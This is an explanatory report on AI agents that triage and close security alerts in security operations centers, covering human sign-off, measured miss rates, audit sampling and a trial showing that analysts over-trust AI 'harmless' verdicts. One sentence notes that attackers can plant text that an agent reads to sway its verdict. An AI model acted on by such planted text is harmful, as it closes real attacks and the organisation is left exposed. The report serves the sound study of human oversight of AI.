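# Human sign-off on security alerts closed or escalated by AI: workload and accountability

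## Security alerts, AI triage and the analyst's signature

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its daily work starts with alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Triage is the first examination of an alert to find out whether it is harmless, and it ends in a decision to close the alert or pass it on for investigation.

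Software companies now sell AI agents that triage security alerts. These agents gather evidence on an alert and give a verdict, and some also close the alerts they classify as harmless. The people in the SOC remain accountable for the result. Where a SOC requires sign-off, a named person records approval of the decision on an alert, so investigators will find that person's name on it if the alert turns out to have been a real break-in.

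### Who handles an alert

There are thousands of SOCs and no two have exactly the same structure, according to MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American non-profit research company. A small business may have no SOC, only an IT employee who handles security among other duties. Larger organisations usually put the SOC under the chief information officer or the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of security.

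Many of the alerts come from a central tool called a security information and event management system, or SIEM. In *To SOC or not to SOC?* (2023), David S, a security architect at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how a SIEM collects logs (running records of logins, network connections and the like), correlates them, checks them against rules and produces alerts for triage. Other tools, such as the monitoring software on laptops and servers, raise their own alerts.

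The rules that generate alerts are broad on purpose, since a narrow rule misses attacks. A rule can match exactly the pattern it was written for and still flag legitimate activity, such as an administrator running an unusual script for good reason, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Only somebody who checks the local circumstances can tell whether an alert is a real attack. In one large SOC, researchers could link only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks, a figure cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026).

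First-line (tier 1) analysts triage alerts. More senior tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders who haven't triggered an alert. Security engineers maintain the tools and tune the rules. A SOC manager runs the operation, and the manager or the CISO has to make sure its work fits the organisation's risk appetite and meets its regulators' requirements.

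Organisations often outsource security monitoring to a third party that covers nights and weekends, or that does first-line triage and escalates to the customer's own staff. Crowley (2026) reports this in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, based on an annual survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. But outside analysts may not know how the customer's systems fit together and may respond more slowly, as David S notes.

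### One login alert, from start to finish

In an invented example, somebody tries a few common passwords overnight against two hundred accounts at a manufacturing firm, a technique called password spraying. One attempt, on a payroll clerk's account, succeeds. A detection rule matches the run of failures followed by a success and raises an alert.

Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that waits five minutes by default before investigating an alert, because some relevant log entries may not have arrived yet. The agent then reads the alert and quickly assesses the risk. If the risk looks low, it ends the investigation without searching further.

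The payroll alert gets past that point, so the agent investigates. It checks the login's network address against Google's records of known malicious addresses and finds when the address first and last appeared in the firm's own systems. It pulls in other material from the same case, searches the network logs and, if the alert involves any programs, reconstructs which started which. Depending on the results, it writes new searches, which might look for earlier logins by the clerk from the same country or changes to the clerk's mailbox after the login. It then gives a verdict (true positive or false positive), a level of confidence and a short explanation. The whole process takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

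Commercial vendors seldom publish the insides of these systems in full, but Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a small one at the University of Oslo and released its instructions and queries. It consists of ordinary software wrapped around three separate calls to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots:

- The first call receives the alert and some summary counts from the logs. It picks up to four ready-made database queries, may write one more of its own, and chooses keywords for a plain text search. The software then runs the searches.
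- The second call condenses everything so far into a summary.
- The third call receives that summary and nothing else. It answers malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation, and the last of these sends the case round again, up to a limit of two passes.

If a log entry is left out at the summary stage, it cannot affect the verdict, even if it is strong evidence of an attack. Commercial agents may divide the work differently, but any system that summarizes a large body of logs before judging them runs the same risk.

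Suppose the agent finds that the payroll login came through a commercial VPN service that several colleagues also use, finds no odd activity afterwards, and judges the alert harmless. What happens next depends on the product and how the SOC has set it up. Microsoft's triage agent in Defender, its security console, is in preview for a few kinds of identity alert, including password spraying. If it judges an alert to be a false alarm, it marks the alert as a false positive and closes it. If it judges the alert malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains that the verdict and confidence score from Google's agent can drive the later steps of a playbook, a scripted sequence of responses. That agent is now generally available and supports closing alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60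 seconds*.

### What the analyst sees, and what stays out of view

An analyst who opens the payroll alert in Microsoft's console sees a card with the verdict and the main evidence for it. Another click shows the steps the agent took, and a diagram shows the path to the decision. To see any of this, the analyst needs permissions at least as broad as the agent's. Google similarly shows the verdict, confidence, an explanation, a timeline of intermediate steps, and suggestions for what to look at next.

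This is much more than many human analysts record in their notes, but it shows only what the agent did and leaves out some of what matters.

The timeline does not list the queries the agent never ran. Intruders who get into a mailbox often set up a rule that forwards or hides messages. If the agent did not look for one, the analyst has to notice the missing check without being prompted.

If an agent searches the mail logs and finds nothing, the result looks the same whether nobody touched the mailbox or the mail server stopped sending its logs. David S warns that monitoring is useless if logging stops and nobody notices, and suggests adding marker entries to the logs so that an alarm goes off when one fails to arrive. An AI agent can make the problem worse by treating an empty result as evidence that nothing happened. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs on recorded attacks,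 all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When the searches came back empty, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the real attack alerts. Newer models may do better, but an empty result still won't prove that there was no attack.

The analyst also cannot see the model's computation, which is arithmetic on a huge number of internal values that neither console displays. The reasons on the card are more text generated by the model. An analyst can check them against the logs and should be able to confirm that the address belongs to a VPN service, but cannot check whether that fact decided the verdict.

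An analyst who disagrees with the agent's classification can change it. Microsoft's agent can learn from such corrections only for email and collaboration alerts, so overruling it on the payroll login would fix that record but not change how the agent handles the next login alert.

### What closing the ticket records

Defender groups related alerts into an incident, which serves as the ticket. Microsoft's instructions for managing incidents show roughly what a signature consists of. Each incident has one owner, either a person or a group. To close it, the analyst sets the status to "Resolved" and types a note explaining why. The analyst also classifies the incident as a true positive, with the type of threat; expected activity, such as a security test; or a false positive. An activity log records any comments and every change made by a user or the system.

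Closing an incident closes all the active alerts inside it, and an analyst can select several incidents in the queue and manage them together. A later investigator could learn from these fields alone who closed the payroll alert, when, and for what stated reason. The fields would not show whether the analyst had opened the login records or had only read the agent's card, unless the analyst had written that down.

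### Right and wrong verdicts

An AI verdict on an alert has four possible outcomes. The table shows invented results for 100,000 alerts, with attacks as rare as in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues mention. An "uncertain" verdict counts as an escalation because a person gets the alert either way.

| | AI escalates | AI closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
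| Harmless activity | 4,990 (false positives) | 95,000 (true negatives) | 99,990 |
| Total | 4,998 | 95,002 | 100,000 |

The two false negatives are real attacks that the AI judged harmless and closed. The false-negative rate divides them by all real attacks, which gives 2 out of 10, or 20%. Dividing them by all closures gives 2 out of 95,002, or about 0.002%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that more than 99.99% of the agent's closures are right, even though the agent misses one attack in five. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because this agent is right about 95% of the time, while a system that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time and miss all ten attacks.

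The term "false positive" is confusing here because it describes the detection rule, not the agent's verdict. When Microsoft's agent labels an alert a "false positive", it means that the rule fired on something harmless. In the table, that verdict is a true negative if the agent is right and a false negative if it is wrong.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the most cautious use of AI, the agent only advises. An analyst opens the payroll alert, reads the agent's findings as they would a colleague's notes, then triages the alert and signs off on their own decision. Google's agent can work this way, with the analyst pressing a button to start an investigation.

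A SOC can instead let the agent propose closures and have a person approve each one, so every AI-closed alert has a human name on it. The payroll alert then stays open in a queue, with a recommendation to close, until somebody agrees.

Under a close-by-default policy, the agent closes alerts it judges harmless, and no person sees them at the time. Some SOCs that work this way later have people reinvestigate a random sample of the closed alerts, called an audit sample. Microsoft's agent tags the incidents it handles, so an analyst can filter the queue for them. A person signs for the alerts in the sample, and perhaps for the policy as a whole, but the payroll alert most likely carries only the agent's name.

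In another arrangement, people see only the alerts the agent escalates, and nobody reviews the ones it closes. This can look the same on screen as closing by default with an audit, because the software settings may be the same. The difference is whether anyone is assigned to review the closed alerts.

Most SOCs can use more than one of these arrangements. Microsoft lets customers choose which types of alert the agent handles, and Google lets them select alerts by rule, log type, user and other criteria. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* promises analysts control of "critical, high-impact actions" while AI automates other decisions, but a SOC that adopts this principle must still decide whether closing an alert is one of those actions. The right arrangement for an alert depends largely on how much harm a wrong closure would cause.

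The name recorded on an automatic closure also depends on how the agent is set up. Microsoft recommends creating a separate identity for the agent. If a customer connects an existing user account instead, Microsoft advises using a dedicated one with a distinct display name, which makes the agent's work easy to tell from a colleague's.

### How common AI use is

The best-known recent figures come from Crowley's survey, which SANS published in June 2026. Its 444 respondents all work in security monitoring or operations, and SOC analysts are the largest single group. AI or machine learning tools are used by 79% of respondents, but only 36% use them as a defined part of the SOC's workflow, while the other 43% use them outside any such workflow. 38% take a vendor's product as it is, 31% customise existing tools and 20% build their own.

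The 79% is an upper limit on the share of SOCs using AI triage agents, and the true share is probably far lower. "AI or machine learning" includes statistical detectors that SOCs have had for years, as well as analysts pasting strange commands into a chatbot. The remaining 21% either prohibit the tools or did not know. The published categories do not include SOCs that allow AI but do not use it, so the 79% may also be a little high.

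The survey also had commercial sponsors. The SANS Institute thanks "our sponsors" on its page for the report. One copy of the report lists Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack testing, as a sponsor. Dataminr, which sells AI-driven threat alerts, describes itself as a sponsor on its own site.

Interviews are more informative about how people in SOCs use these tools. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners, from analysts to CISOs, at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them had used language models, and the researchers found many of them through their own industry contacts, so the sample cannot show how common adoption is. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and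 analysing incidents. They were still keen to adopt more, partly because they felt that competitors left them little choice. As they handed over more work, their worry shifted from the false alarms that have long taken up SOCs' time to the attacks they might miss by relying too much on the model.

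## Measuring how often the AI closes a real attack

When an AI agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst spends time investigating it and discovers the mistake. But if the agent closes an alert about a real attack, that alert leaves the queue and looks like the thousands the agent closed correctly. The SOC may learn of the mistake weeks later, when the intruder sets off another alert or encrypts the company's files, or it may never learn of it. A SOC that relies on its analysts' complaints will therefore hear plenty about false alarms and almost nothing about wrong closures. If it adjusts the agent to stop the complaints, the agent will probably close more real attacks.

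Vendors' figures can have the same gap. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) reports a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for the company's own monitoring service, but not the number of missed attacks. Rapid7 says its analysts validated the system but doesn't explain how.

A SOC therefore has to look for wrong closures. It can first test the agent on old alerts whose outcomes it knows, then run the agent silently alongside its analysts on new ones. Once the agent starts closing real alerts, people can reinvestigate a random sample of the closures. Testing in this order gives the SOC two chances to find a failing agent before it closes any real alerts.

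### Replaying old alerts

A replay test runs the agent on alerts from past months, including every confirmed intrusion the SOC can find. The agent gets each alert and the logs from that time, but not the outcome, and someone counts how many attacks it closes. The SOC has to keep later information out of the test. An attacker's network address may have been unknown in March but on blocklists by June, so an agent that looks it up today has an easier task than it would have had in March.

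Tuning can also introduce hindsight. If a SOC uses old alerts to adjust the agent's instructions, it should test the agent on later ones. Ndichu and colleagues recommend this split by date. They also recommend setting an acceptable miss rate first, comparing how much of the queue each system removes at that rate, and reporting how the results decay over time.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) shows that the date of the test alerts can matter a lot. The researchers, two of whom work at the Chinese internet company Baidu, used real alerts from a large company's SOC. For each of four kinds of alert, a language model kept rewriting the agent's instructions until the agent caught every threat among 100 older alerts. They then tested the agent on 150 later alerts of each kind. It still caught every threat for three kinds, but for alerts about suspicious programs running on a computer, it missed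 about 12 of 60 threats, despite having caught all of them among the older alerts.

A perfect score on later alerts can be weak evidence when few of those alerts are real threats. One of the three successful kinds of alert had only five real threats in its later set. An agent that misses 45% of such threats would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

A replay that contains only attacks the SOC has already studied and tuned for will also tend to understate how often the agent closes real attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a small language model to triage simulated alerts and left ten types of attack out of the training. The model wrongly closed 11% of attack alerts of the types it had trained on and 36% of those of the types left out.

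Replay also counts analysts' past mistakes as correct answers. If an analyst dismissed a real attack and nobody noticed, the record lists it as harmless, and an agent that dismisses it again is marked correct. Staged attacks avoid this problem because the people who run them know what they did. A SOC with few confirmed intrusions should probably ask its penetration testers to stage some.

### Running the agent silently beside analysts

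In silent running, the agent investigates live alerts and records its verdicts, but it cannot close any alerts. Analysts do not see the verdicts, so their own judgments stay independent of the agent's.

Afterwards, somebody compares the two sets of decisions. The most important cases are the alerts that an analyst escalated but the agent would have closed. A senior analyst should settle each of these. Some alerts that both dismissed also need a second review, because both may have missed an attack.

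Silent running tests the agent on the SOC's current logs, with all their delays and gaps. But real attacks are rare, so evidence builds up slowly. If a SOC gets 4,200 alerts a day and one in 10,000 is a real attack, as in the large SOC mentioned earlier, a month of silent running will include about 13 real attacks. Even if the agent catches all 13, its true miss rate could still be as high as 20%. Staged attacks also help, and they pass through the SOC's own detection rules and logs.

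### What controlled tests have found

Most published miss rates come from staged or simulated attacks. ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues built for their study of agent designs, comes closest to a tier 1 analyst's job. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network, including a multi-stage attack, through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Each agent received a single alert and had to decide what to search for. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack.

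The five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which read the alert, ran up to three searches and decided, did best. More computation did not help. Two designs had the model check its own work before finishing, and the checking made both less accurate. One corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

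The researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 7 of the 225, or 3.1%. One agent investigates and reaches a verdict. Another challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge agent then decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA's rules make closing an alert harder than escalating it, because closing requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a reasonably complete search. On average, it made 4.8 queries before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, and nearly all of the alerts it sent were real.

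AIDA's low miss rate probably comes more from the investigator's instructions, which warn that an empty search is not evidence of safety, than from the debate between the agents. The judge overruled the investigator on 31 alerts, all of them harmless ones that the investigator had wanted to escalate, so the debate caught no attacks that the investigator had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator working alone caught 50, the same number as the full system.

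The 3.1% also mostly reflects website scanning, which produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The other five came from scanning for network services and an attempt to gain administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a reason not to apply the 3.1% to other stages of an intrusion. On a second recorded attack, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA missed 1 of 20 attack alerts.

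Agents do better when they are given the evidence. In the tests for *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50 attacks in one set and correctly dismissed 46 of the 50 false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is newer than the model in ALERT-BENCH, so the need to search for evidence does not explain the whole difference. But finding the evidence is a large part of triage, and a test that supplies it cannot measure how often an agent fails to find it.

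In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent they built at Amazon Web Services. They replayed 129 patterns from past incidents in purpose-built cloud accounts and used a language model to write variations, which gave 794 cases. The agent missed 14 of the 475 real attacks (2.9%). It rejected 234 of the 319 false alarms (73.4%) and escalated the other 85.

This agent tends to escalate, which does little harm in a test where 60% of the cases are attacks. In a SOC where one alert in 10,000 is real, an agent that escalates 27% of the harmless ones would send analysts more than 1,000 of every 4,000 alerts. The SOC would want to make the agent less cautious, and the agent would then probably miss more attacks than it did in the test.

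Begimher and colleagues also compare their agent with tier 2 analysts, who they say detect about 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. By those figures, the agent would be better at catching attacks and about equal on false alarms. The paper cites only "SOC operational data" for these ranges, with no dataset, number of analysts or method, and no analysts triaged the 794 cases for comparison. It is also hard to see how ordinary operational data could yield a human detection rate, because missed attacks go unnoticed whether an analyst or the AI missed them. The comparison should carry no weight in a decision to replace human triage.

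An attack often sets off several alerts, so wrongly closing one doesn't always mean missing the attack. Canale counted both wrong closures and missed attacks in a simulation of a large cloud provider. Gemini 4, Google's current model, removed about 90% of the false alarms. It also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, leaving no open alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that had raised one.

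Canale then built a pipeline that grouped related evidence better and limited what Gemini could close. Alerts with high risk scores went straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only when it stated high confidence. Over three simulations, the model's decisions determined whether 25 detected attacks kept at least one open alert, and all 25 did. On three new simulations, however, the model's closures left four attacks with no open alert. REFINE also had a perfect record that did not hold on new data.

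### Figures from live SOCs

The best-documented figure from live use is for AACT, a system at Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' systems. AACT uses a statistical model, not a language model, to predict from analysts' past decisions whether they would open an investigation into a new alert, and it closes the alert if the predicted chance is low enough. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, report that it processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. Two of the three authors work at Sophos, so the figure comes from the vendor itself.

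To check AACT, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. A "false negative" here is an alert that an analyst would have investigated, whether or not it was an attack, so a real attack that analysts would also have dismissed does not count as a miss. Turcotte and colleagues estimate less than one wrong closure per customer per week. They add that in all but two cases, the events behind the missed alerts had also raised other alerts.

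A miss rate also depends partly on the score below which the system closes alerts. If Sophos raises that score for AACT, the queue shrinks and AACT misses more attacks. A buyer who asks a vendor for a miss rate should therefore also ask what share of alerts the system closed at that threshold.

Readers cannot calculate the miss rate from some published scores. In *CORTEX* (2025), Wei, Tay and colleagues, several of whom work at the vendor Fluency Security, tested a team of agents on investigations from live SOCs and reported an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into a single number, so a system that misses many attacks and raises few false alarms can score the same as one that does the reverse.

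### Why agents close real attacks

Missing records are a common cause of wrongly closed attack alerts. In ALERT-BENCH, a design that searched step by step closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Hard cases might produce both empty searches and wrong verdicts, so this doesn't prove that empty searches caused the wrong closures. But across all five designs, empty searches changed the closure rate for harmless alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points. An agent that closes alerts after empty searches will look accurate day to day because most alerts are harmless.

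Sometimes the search is too narrow. AIDA missed its one attack alert in the second recording after searching for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three agents reached the same wrong verdict.

In other cases the logs never existed. The Amazon agent relied on a log of actions in a cloud account, which does not record what programs do inside a server. On attacks involving malicious files, it got 96.3% of the verdicts right but found only 18% of the facts that an investigator would have to investigate to find. Many of those verdicts were presumably based on little more than the alert itself. An agent that works this way may judge typical attacks correctly but close one whose alert looks mild.

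Agents also lack local knowledge. An agent with no record that the payroll clerk left the firm last month may treat a login from the clerk's home town as normal. When Canale removed the tables that link devices and accounts to their owners, the share of all attacks that a smaller Gemini model left for analysts to find fell from 30% to 21%. Wei and colleagues also list incomplete context from tools among their system's weaknesses. Local knowledge can also go out of date, though this does not always lead to wrong closures. For one of the four kinds of alert in REFINE, almost 88% of the harmless alerts in the later period came from programs the agent had not encountered before, and it escalated too many of them.

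Attacks that arrive inside trusted software are also difficult, because the evidence of trust is genuine. In 2023, attackers put malicious code into the desktop phone app of the software company 3CX, and customers received it as a properly signed update from their supplier. An agent that checks the program's publisher, whether its signature is valid and whether many other companies use it would get correct and reassuring answers on all three. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 3CX breach to argue that agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. The case illustrates the risk, but it does not show how any AI agent would have performed.

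While REFINE was developing instructions for alerts about stolen credentials, one version added a rule that excused programs with strong signs of being trusted. Overall accuracy rose from 56% to 86%, but the agent began to miss two of the eight real threats. A SOC that looked only at accuracy would have adopted the rule.

Attackers can also write some of the text that an agent reads, and this text can sway its verdict.

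### Auditing live closures

Once the agent closes alerts on its own, auditing a sample of those closures is the direct way to find wrong ones. The SOC should draw the sample at random. Auditors who pick suspicious-looking closures may well find more attacks, but they cannot use those to estimate how many remain among the other closures.

Suppose the AI closes 4,000 alerts a day and people re-examine 100 of them, chosen at random. After 30 days they have checked 3,000 closures and found no real attack. If the AI wrongly closes a real attack in a share *p* of all closures, each sampled closure has a 1 − *p* chance of being correct, and the chance that all 3,000 are correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. That value is the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were higher, people would have less than a 5% chance of finding no attack in the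 sample.

At 4,000 closures a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means 4 wrong closures daily. A month in which the audit finds no errors could therefore still include about 120 missed attacks. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick estimate of the upper bound on the error rate after any audit that finds no errors.

The same formula gives the chance that the audit will find anything:

| True rate of wrong closures | Wrong closures among 4,000 a day | Chance that 3,000 checks include at least one |
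|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 a day | 95% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2 a day | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 every five days | 26% |
| 1 in 47,500 | 1 every twelve days | 6% |

The last row matches the hypothetical agent from earlier, which missed one attack in five. In 94% of months, this audit would find none of the attacks that agent missed.

To turn the audit's result into a false-negative rate, the SOC also needs to know how many attacks the agent caught. If the agent escalated 10 real attacks during the month, a clean audit that cannot rule out 120 wrong closures cannot rule out a false-negative rate above 90%. A rate that high is unlikely, but the evidence against it has to come from replay and staged attacks.

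In the same 100 checks, auditors can also record closures where the alert was harmless but the agent's evidence did not justify closing it, for example because its searches returned nothing. These should be far more common than missed attacks, so a month of checks can measure their rate reasonably well. A sudden rise would suggest that a log source has failed or that an update has changed the agent's behaviour.

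Larger audits tighten the bound only slowly. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 closures are wrong, auditors need about 30,000 checks that find no attacks, which would take 300 days at this pace. The vendor may well have replaced the model by then. After a major change to the model, the detection rules or the logs, the SOC should restart the count, because the earlier checks describe a different system. If the audit finds one attack in 3,000 checks, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 630, or 6 wrong closures a day.

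#### When auditors miss errors

These figures assume that auditors recognise every wrong closure they examine. Auditors will miss some, so the SOC should divide the bound by the share they recognise. If they recognise 80% of wrong closures, the bound after a clean month is 1 in 800, or 5 a day. If they recognise half, it is 1 in 500, or 8 a day.

A SOC can estimate the share of wrongly closed attacks that its auditors catch by planting known attacks in the audit, presented as ordinary AI closures. The estimate holds only for attacks similar to the planted ones. If an attack left no trace in the logs, the auditor will probably dismiss it for the same reason the AI did, and dividing the number of attacks found by an average catch rate will not correct for that.

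#### Sampling some kinds of alert more heavily

A simple random sample consists mostly of the most common alerts. Suppose 3,600 of the 4,000 daily closures concern suspicious email and 400 concern administrator accounts. A random sample of 100 closures each day will include about 10 administrator closures. If reviewers find no wrong closures in a month, the SOC can conclude only that at most 1 in 100 administrator closures is wrong, which could still be 4 a day.

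In stratified sampling, the SOC divides the closures into groups and decides how many to check in each. If it checks 50 email and 50 administrator closures a day, the bound for administrator accounts falls from 4 wrong closures a day to 0.8, while the bound for email rises from 4 to about 7. This is worthwhile if a missed attack on an administrator account would do much more harm than one through email.

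The SOC must then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose the 1,500 administrator checks turn up 3 attacks and the 1,500 email checks turn up none. Pooling the checks would give a rate of 3 in 3,000 and an estimate of 4 wrong closures a day. The correct estimate applies the administrator rate of 3 in 1,500 only to the 400 daily administrator closures, which gives 0.8 wrong closures a day.

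Sophos uses stratified sampling for AACT. It groups alerts by the behaviour they detect and gives each category an equal share of the sample, so rare kinds of alert still reach analysts. Sophos also uses the sampled alerts as new training data. It does not train AACT on alerts that AACT closed on its own, because that would treat AACT's past verdicts as the truth.

#### Deciding when to stop the agent

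Acceptance sampling is a method from factories, where an inspector tests a few items from a batch and rejects the whole batch if too many are faulty. In a SOC, a batch might be one week's closures of one kind of alert, and the permitted number of wrong closures would normally be zero. If the auditors find a wrong closure, the SOC stops the agent from closing that kind of alert and reopens similar closures from the batch.

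A pass is weak evidence when the sample is small. If a SOC checks 100 of a day's 4,000 closures, a batch with 4 missed attacks will pass about 90% of the time, and one with 40 will still pass 36% of the time. The SOC can collect more checks by making each batch cover more days, but an intruder then has more time to act before anyone reopens the alert.

Chen and colleagues include a zero-tolerance rule in the design of REFINE. People check a sample of the alerts that the agent has closed, and a single missed threat triggers a rewrite of the agent's instructions using recent alerts. Chen and colleagues do not give a sample size or test this stage in their experiments. The new instructions apply only to future alerts, so the SOC still has to recheck the alerts that the agent closed under the old instructions.

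## Whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Sign-offs and audits both rely on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. Microsoft ran the most direct test of this, a randomized trial. Analysts who could see the AI's verdicts missed almost half of the malicious emails it had labelled harmless, while analysts working without the AI missed about one in six.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that triages emails employees report as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft, but the 167 security analysts in the trial came from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not, one at a time, and could not change earlier answers. Every email came with a folder of evidence, including its text, links and screenshots of the linked pages. Bono discarded 13 sets of answers that scored below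 40%, which is worse than guessing.

Chance decided which of three groups each analyst joined:

- The control group (52 people) got the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The "Aware" group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open its written reasons. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The "Blind" group (59 people) got the emails in that same order, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

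The emails came from a set of 93 reported by Microsoft employees. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created its mistakes. For a wrong "harmless" verdict, Bono took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached the reasons the agent had given for a similar harmless email. For instance, Bono gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation written for a real one. Each queue had one wrong "harmless" verdict and one wrong "malicious" verdict. Bono told the Aware group, accurately, that the agent was right in about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones.

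The table shows how often each group misjudged the emails. The control group never saw the verdicts in the first column.

| Email and AI verdict | Misjudged by Aware group | Misjudged by control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI says malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, AI says harmless (planted) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, AI says harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, AI says malicious (planted) | 54% | 48% |

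The difference is statistically significant only in the two rows where the AI's verdict was "harmless". These verdicts helped analysts avoid many false alarms when they were correct, but analysts missed far more attacks when they were wrong.

The first two rows use the same small pool of malicious emails, and the control group missed them equally often in both. The Aware group missed 12% of them when the label was "malicious" and 46% when it was "harmless". Some of that gap could come from the order of the queue, because the Aware group always saw the malicious email labeled "harmless" after the suspicious emails, among a long run of harmless ones. The Blind group saw the same order without labels, so its results could separate the effect of the labels from that of the order, but Bono does not report how often it missed these emails.

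#### Why the analysts agreed with the AI

A person can miss more attacks by getting worse at telling them from harmless activity, or by wanting more evidence before calling something an attack. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*). If *H* is the share of attacks that people call malicious, *F* is the share of harmless emails that they call malicious, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

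*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

For the control group, *H* is 83% and *F* is 35%, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a criterion of −0.3. For the Aware group on emails marked harmless, *H* is 54% and *F* is 14%, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a criterion of +0.5. These rough figures from group averages suggest that the analysts could still tell attacks from harmless emails almost as well as before, but wanted much stronger evidence to contradict a "harmless" verdict.

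The pay gave analysts a reason to accept the AI's judgment that an email was harmless. They earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email. The AI marked 20 of each analyst's emails harmless, including one attack. An analyst who judged those 20 as the control group did would call about 7.5 of them malicious and would catch the attack about 80% of the time. Overriding the AI on all 7.5 would therefore gain about 3.3 points and lose about 6.7. It would break even only if catching an attack earned eight times as many points as clearing a harmless email. Pay depended on speed as well as accuracy, and ranged from $35 for most people to $85 for the top tenth, so a long investigation could cost an analyst money.

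In a SOC, one missed attack can easily cost more than eight needless investigations. But if managers judge analysts by how many alerts they clear and how few false alarms they escalate, they have much the same reason to agree with the AI as Bono's analysts did.

#### Wrong "malicious" verdicts

Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny. The Aware group accepted 54% of the wrong verdicts, while the control group misjudged 48% of the same emails without any prompting. The Aware group also spent about 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group.

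The paper gives these times as 2.8 and 1.9 seconds per email, but the unit must be minutes, because nobody could open a folder of evidence and judge it in 2.8 seconds. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and twenty harmless ones at 1.8 minutes each come to 50 minutes, close to the paper's total of 50.5 for the Aware group.

The evidence against rubber-stamping is weaker than Bono suggests. Each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the comparison is based on about 56 answers in one group and 52 in the other. With so few answers, the true effect of the AI's label could be anywhere from about 13 percentage points fewer errors to 25 points more.

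### What the trial implies for closing by default

Bono argues that having analysts review emails the agent judged "harmless" takes time and adds little protection, because they mostly agree with the agent's verdicts. The paper therefore recommends closing these emails by default, as the product already did. As evidence, it reports large gains in attacks caught per minute of analysts' time.

The same result can support the opposite conclusion, because the analysts' review was much less reliable than unaided judgment on wrongly cleared attacks, the mistakes that sign-off is most needed to catch. A SOC that relies on sign-off to make its closures safe might find that analysts approve nearly half of the wrong ones.

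The trial's figures allow an estimate of how many attacks each arrangement would catch. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent wrongly clears 20 of them, the error rate Bono built into the queues.

| What analysts review | Attacks caught out of 100 | Harmless emails cleared by the AI that analysts call malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Only the emails the AI calls malicious | 70 | None |
| All emails, with the verdicts shown | 81 | 14% |
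| All emails, with "harmless" verdicts hidden | 87 | 35% |

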